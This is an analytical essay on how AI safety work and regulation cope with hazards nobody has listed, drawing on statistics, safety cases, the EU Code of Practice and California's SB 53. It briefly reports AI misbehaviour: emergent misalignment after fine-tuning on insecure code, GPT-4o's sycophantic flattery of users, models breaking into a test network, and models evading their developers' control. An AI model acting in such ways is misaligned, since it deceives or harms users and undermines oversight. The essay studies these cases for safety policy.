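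The statistics can work without a list of scenarios. Consider automatic emergency braking, which might brake for no reason and cause a car behind to crash into it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out an example from the standard. Divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get B, the average distance between collisions. The system must then brake falsely no more than once per distance B. If false braking happens at random at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none over a test distance d is

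P(none) = e^(−d/B).

At d = 3B this is just under 5 per cent. If a test fleet drives 3B without any false braking, that is fairly good evidence that the system meets the limit. The testers don't need to know what might set off the brakes, because the test counts false braking from every cause, including causes nobody has imagined.

This avoids part of the argument from models, but only if the test drives resemble ordinary driving and someone has named false braking as the thing to count. The distances can also be enormous. Betschinske and colleagues say that the same calculation gives infeasible distances for higher levels of automation, yet they found no alternative that could fully replace road testing. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard does not specify how to measure the size of the set of hazardous scenarios. The standard also requires companies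 to monitor their vehicles after release, which is sensible because some scenarios will be discovered only then.

Other industries usually document safety in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to write every doubt into the case, then either refute it or accept it openly as a residual risk. Their high standard for the finished argument is that its authors should be unable to conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. But a team with little imagination would meet this standard sooner, because it depends on what the team can conceive of. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and Rushby do allow for "true unknowns" and recommend designing systems that can recover from shocks nobody planned for.

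Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it is currently unclear which hazards a frontier AI developer should list. They also say that someone must own each residual risk, which means deciding whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. This works for a risk that someone has described, such as the chance that a safeguard against weapons advice fails. Nobody can make that decision about an undescribed hazard, though a company can set aside money and staff for surprises.

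### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. A survey never catches every species, but ecologists can use the number caught only once to help estimate how many were missed. Testers can apply the same reasoning to failures.

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and sort the failures into types, with at most one failure per run. Twelve types appear exactly once, six appear exactly twice, and the rest appear more often. Write n for the number of runs, f₁ for the number of types seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next run shows a new type:

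P(new type) ≈ f₁/n = 12/1,000 = 1.2 per cent.

To see why, pick one of the 1,000 runs at random and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown a new type only if no other run showed that type. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 runs.

Anne Chao's estimator, from 1984, puts a lower bound on f₀, the number of types that exist but have not appeared:

f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂) = 144/12 = 12.

The bound comes from comparing the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice. If a type appears λ times on average in 1,000 runs, its chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each of these over all types gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the expected f₁ is at most twice the product of the expected f₀ and the expected f₂. Rearranging gives Chao's formula.

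There may be far more than 12 unseen types. If a thousand further types each had a one in ten million chance of occurring per run, probably none of them would appear in the test.

Both estimates assume that future runs will be like the test runs. Suppose the testers held only short conversations, but 5 per cent of real conversations go on for hours, and half of those fail in some new way. The chance of a new failure in the next real conversation is then 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 50, or about 3.6 per cent, which is three times the estimate. The testers could not tell this from their results. Automated red teaming also violates the assumption, because it selects probes to find failures rather than to match ordinary use.

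The estimates also don't measure severity. The 12 missing types might all be badly formatted tables, or one might be a working recipe for a nerve agent. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 test runs, but it would happen about once a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day. Testers count a type only if they recognise it as a failure, so the estimate of 12 leaves out harms that their criteria don't cover.

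The Good–Turing figure is still useful as a warning. If testers keep finding failures they have never seen before, they should keep testing. But a low figure does not justify stopping, since the tests may just have been too similar.

### Surprises from frontier models

Some surprises from frontier models were much closer to unknown unknowns than others. A good candidate is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that favoured AI enslaving humans and others that gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers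 to those questions.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the users requested it for a computer security class. That model showed almost none of the effect, so the flawed code alone does not explain it. The apparent deception of the user seems to matter.

Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real results with invented ones. The respondents rated the real ones as highly surprising. This is good evidence that the field did not expect the effect, but it can't show that nobody had thought of it. Respondents have to read a description of a result before they can rate it, and by then they are aware of it, so the survey measured how unlikely the result seemed. The stronger evidence of unawareness is that nobody seems to have been testing for the effect before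 publication, though anyone who trains a model can test for it now.

OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter and agree with its user, was by contrast an unknown known. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the other tests and a trial with users looked good. A longer list of hazards would not have helped much, since sycophancy was already familiar. The company needed a test for it and more willingness to act on the testers' doubts.

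The jump in hacking ability during 2026 was a known unknown, though its speed may have surprised many people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had built a simulated company network to find out when a model could break into it. In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into this network, its hardest, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

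Researchers had argued for years about whether such jumps are predictable. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored at about chance level and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring, which can make a steady improvement in skill look sudden. For example, if an answer has ten digits and all ten must be right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 per cent, while one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time scores 35 per cent.

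Later work gave each side some support. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model predicts text well enough, even with smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Researchers can use this method to anticipate a sudden jump in ability, but only on a task they have already chosen.

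## What unforeseeable hazards do and do not justify in AI policy

If nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, perhaps governments and AI companies should prepare for hazards that are on nobody's list. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring hazards that nobody has listed.
2. Some of them could be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Broad measures, which work without anyone knowing what the hazard is, would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

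Experience supports the first premise better than the limits of hazard lists do, because a list that nobody can prove complete may still be complete. Emergent misalignment surprised people who study how models go wrong, and developers keep giving models new abilities and new uses. In what philosophers call the preface paradox, an author who has checked every statement in a long book has good reason to believe each one, yet may sensibly write in the preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. A safety team can likewise be satisfied with its work on every hazard it listed and still expect to have missed one.

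The Washington Legal Foundation, an American legal advocacy group, doubts that anyone can forecast AI catastrophes. In *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), it points out that scientists can study past asteroid strikes but not past AI catastrophes, and that the brightest experts have made "dazzlingly wrong predictions" about technology. This supports the first premise, because experts who forecast badly will also leave hazards off their lists. It is a better objection to the second premise, because if nobody can foresee how AI will develop, it is hard to see how anyone knows that the missing hazards include a catastrophe.

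### How bad the missing hazards might be

The usual argument for the second premise starts from how harms are distributed. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is many times taller than average, but earthquakes and epidemics have long tails, so one event can do more damage than hundreds of others together. If a thousand accidents have a median impact of 3 and a mean of 4, adding one with an impact of 10,000 leaves the median at 3 but raises the mean to about 14. Even a careful estimate based on the first thousand accidents would have put the average harm at less than a third of the new figure.

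Past data can also mislead people about whether a risk is worth taking. For example, a player in a lottery that pays $15 with a probability of 99.9 per cent and otherwise costs them $10,000 gains about $5 a round on average. If the chance of losing is 0.3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the player loses about $15 a round on average. A player who wins 500 rounds in a row still can't be sure which lottery they are in, because such a run has a 61 per cent chance in the good lottery and a 22 per cent chance in the bad one.

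The harms from AI may well have a long tail. One model can serve millions of people and many other systems, so a single fault can spread quickly, and the technology is too new for the lack of past catastrophes to be very reassuring. On this view, waiting for more data is a mistake, since most of the new data will come from ordinary accidents. Governments that ignored epidemiologists' warnings had to compete for protective equipment once COVID-19 arrived.

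This is a good argument for preparing for tail events, but epidemiologists had already listed a pandemic as a risk, and a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen is a listed risk too. The second premise also requires that the tail contain disasters nobody has listed. That seems likely enough, but we can't establish it from a chart of past accidents.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that some unforeseen human-made risk will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century, according to MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change are about 1 in 1,000 each. He adds that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the unforeseen risks anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. MichaelA was surprised that the 1 in 30 estimate was so high, and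 also that Ord thought a factor of three was enough to cover the uncertainty.

Ord's 1 in 30 figure covers unforeseen risks from every technology, and he estimates the risk from unaligned AI separately at 1 in 10, so the 1 in 30 is not an estimate of the risk from unforeseen AI hazards. About four years later, Ord gave a talk on how the risks had changed, in which he set out to cover climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. He did not list unforeseen risks, which would have been hard to reassess because nobody had identified them.

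The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes arguments about existential risk for shifting to whichever dangers are hardest to check, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Ord's estimates fit this pattern. They are low for climate change, which scientists have studied for decades, and much higher for risks that nobody can study because nobody knows what they are.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad attacks a related argument, that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Suppose someone assigns a 99 per cent probability to a theory that an AI system would kill 1,000 people, and 1 per cent to a theory that it would kill a billion. The expected death toll is about 10 million, nearly all of it from the second theory. If the second theory's probability is one in a million instead, the expected toll falls to about 2,000. The conclusion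 depends almost entirely on that probability, for which there may be very little evidence, and Thorstad wants extensive argument before anyone assigns an implausible claim even 1 per cent.

One reply is that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that a probability of one in a million also needs support. Thorstad's complaint shows that Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 has little support, but not that the true figure is lower.

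How much this matters depends on the policy. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and some measure would halve its probability. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth the money if the probability is above 1 in 50,000, so it would still be worthwhile if Ord's figure were a thousand times too high. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability must be above 1 in 50. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 would justify that expense, but 1 in 90, which is within his own margin of error, would not. Cheap measures can therefore be justified despite Thorstad's objection, but only if there is good reason to think they work, and the halving assumed in this example was also made up.

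### Unforeseen benefits and unforeseen harms of rules

Precaution can also cause harm that nobody foresees. AI might lead to an unexpected treatment for a disease, and a rule that delayed the work would then cause deaths that nobody could count. The legal scholar Noam Kolt favours more regulation, but in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) he writes that the most significant benefits and drawbacks of AI regulation are themselves likely to be "unknown unknowns". He gives the example of pandemic lockdowns, some of which did harm by reducing access to healthcare, and warns that heavy restrictions on AI could hold back tools that would make it safer.

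Kolt therefore rejects a strict precautionary principle, which would put safety above every other goal. But he wants regulators to give extra weight to the worst cases, and draws on Cass Sunstein's discussion of the maximin rule, which favors the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Sunstein thinks the rule is usually a bad guide but can be useful under Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities.

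Maximin needs a list of outcomes, and unknown unknowns are missing from it. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a regulator chooses between letting a company release a model at once and making it release the model in stages.

| | The model is safe | The model has a dangerous flaw | A pandemic begins that the model could help to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 100 | −1,000 | −300 |
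| Release in stages | 60 | −200 | −1,500 |

If the regulator has thought of only the first two outcomes, the worst case is −1,000 for release at once and −200 for release in stages, so maximin favours release in stages. Once somebody mentions the pandemic, the worst case for release in stages falls to −1,500, and maximin favours release at once. Maximin doesn't require probabilities, but it is very sensitive to which outcomes people have thought of.

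A better answer to the objection is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A regulator who delays a useful model can approve it a month later, but nobody can undo an extinction. This favours reversible precautions. Delay can still cause irreversible harm, such as when patients die waiting for a treatment. A temporary rule can also become hard to repeal once firms and officials have adapted to it.

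### Which measures work without a list

The hardest objection to the third premise is that rules against unforeseeable hazards are premature almost by definition. Legislators who cannot describe a hazard cannot tell whether their rule would prevent it. The rule imposes costs at once, most heavily on small firms, while each year of waiting would give legislators more evidence for writing a better one. The Washington Legal Foundation's doubts about forecasting lead naturally to this position.

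The argument for waiting for evidence is convincing against rules that prescribe a particular design. It is much weaker against a duty to report accidents, because such reports produce that evidence. It also depends on early accidents being small enough to learn from, which the long-tail argument gives some reason to doubt.

At the other extreme, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025), part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI development to walking through a minefield. A sensible party would avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and find some way not to step on the ones it can't yet detect. The paper reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and finds measures of the third kind "largely absent". It calls for each company to estimate its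 total risk, including unknown unknowns, declare how much risk it will accept, and stop if the estimate is higher.

A company could begin a rough estimate of this kind from its own record. If four of its last twenty serious problems were missing from its list before release, it should not claim that the list covers nearly everything. But that figure would not show how bad the next omission might be, and Thorstad's complaint applies to any number meant to show that. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful because others can criticise it. This is reasonable as long as nobody later treats the guess as a measurement.

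Much of their critique concerns hazards that people already know about. Their counter-example to Anthropic's claims of thoroughness is highly persuasive AI, a known unknown that Anthropic had left out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. They also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so their case for stopping depends largely on a danger they have foreseen. Unforeseen hazards alone won't justify a halt to someone who doesn't share that belief. Halting is the only sure way to avoid undetected hazards ahead, but it is good advice only if the current situation is safe.

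Kolt's proposals are less drastic. Regulators should anticipate large-scale harms, use a varied set of measures that are unlikely to fail together, check that the measures still work as AI spreads, keep testing new ones, and give weight to the worst cases. Variety matters a great deal for hazards nobody has listed. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them. But if the same team designed all three around the same list of attacks, a new kind of attack may get past them all.

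The testing matters because, when no disaster follows a precaution, it is hard to tell whether the precaution worked or was a waste. Kolt suggests rewarding people who find flaws in high-risk systems. Regulators would randomly assign participants to different rewards and plant hidden flaws to see whether anyone reports them. This would measure only whether the scheme finds the kinds of flaw that regulators know how to plant, but that is still more evidence than most policies can offer.

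Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup and work on paper for a week will cope better with an AI-run cyberattack, a flood or a software fault. People can see the benefit without identifying the hazard or accepting Ord's number. But resilience helps least with the irreversible catastrophes in the second premise, because it depends on something being left to recover.

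Response plans have similar advantages. A company can't write instructions for an emergency that nobody has described, but it can decide in advance who will meet, who can order a model's withdrawal, and how quickly. It can also limit what a model has access to, so that a surprise does less damage. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. A company cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, which is a good reason to be more careful before making a model downloadable.

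### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, released in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, starting with broad categories such as public health and society as a whole, and using past incidents, near misses and information from regulators.

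In this search, a company might well find the harm from millions of people following the same sound investment advice, since the Code's prompts include economic security and the number of people who use a model. But the company might then rule the risk out, because a "systemic risk" under the Act must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weaker model could give the same advice.

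The Code also requires open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but this requirement appears among the steps for analysing each risk the company has already identified. Testers studying cyberattacks may find something unrelated and would presumably report it, but the Code does not clearly require anyone to test a model without a particular risk in mind. Companies must add a safety margin to their judgement of each listed risk. They must also monitor models after release, which is probably the Code's most useful provision for hazards nobody listed.

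CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as covering "a range of foreseeable harms". The Act's definition is slightly wider because it includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so an effect nobody could have foreseen can count once it has happened.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, has a narrower definition. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

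- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" excludes less than it seems to. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether people could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. If California's courts read the statute similarly, a model that escaped control by a method nobody had imagined could still be a foreseeable risk. Limiting a duty of assessment to what a developer can foresee also makes sense, because nobody can assess the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York's RAISE Act, as then proposed, was stricter because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the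 developer's activities.

The other limits probably exclude more. The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up across millions of conversations. A human-directed cyberattack that uses a model's help does not seem to fit any of the three categories, although people have worried about such attacks for years. A new kind of disaster that fits none of the categories is also outside the definition, even if it kills thousands of people.

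The foreseeability test also affects the duty to report accidents, where the case for it is much weaker. Developers must report any loss of control that injures or kills someone, whether or not anyone foresaw it. But the provision for other large harms covers only harm from a "catastrophic risk", so it has the same limits as that definition. A duty to report any incident above a certain size, whatever the cause, would cover far more surprises with little extra burden. The statute requires a yearly review of some definitions, including "frontier model", but not of "catastrophic risk".

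### How companies look for unlisted risks

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight companies identify unknown risks. It used safety frameworks that five of them had published between April and September that year.

| Company | How its framework dealt with unknown risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No specified measures for finding new areas of risk before release, though the company used red teaming and paid outsiders to find flaws |
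| OpenAI | Red teaming, adversarial testing and payments to outsiders for finding flaws |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas, and early-warning tests |
| Meta | Workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, followed by new tests if they found any |
| xAI | No explicit process, though it emphasised realistic test environments |
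| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No published framework found |

The procedures in the comparison have different aims. Someone rewarded for getting round a model's safeguards has usually found a new route to a harm already on the list, such as advice on making a weapon. Only Meta's workshops aimed to find new kinds of catastrophe, and they could find only those the invited experts thought of.

These frameworks change often, so the comparison covers 2025 and can't be relied on for current practice. SB 53 requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which Collman and colleagues reviewed, listed three areas of misuse, and by September the company had added harmful manipulation. That was an improvement, but people had been warning about manipulation for years, so the addition is little evidence that the company could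 find a hazard nobody had thought of.
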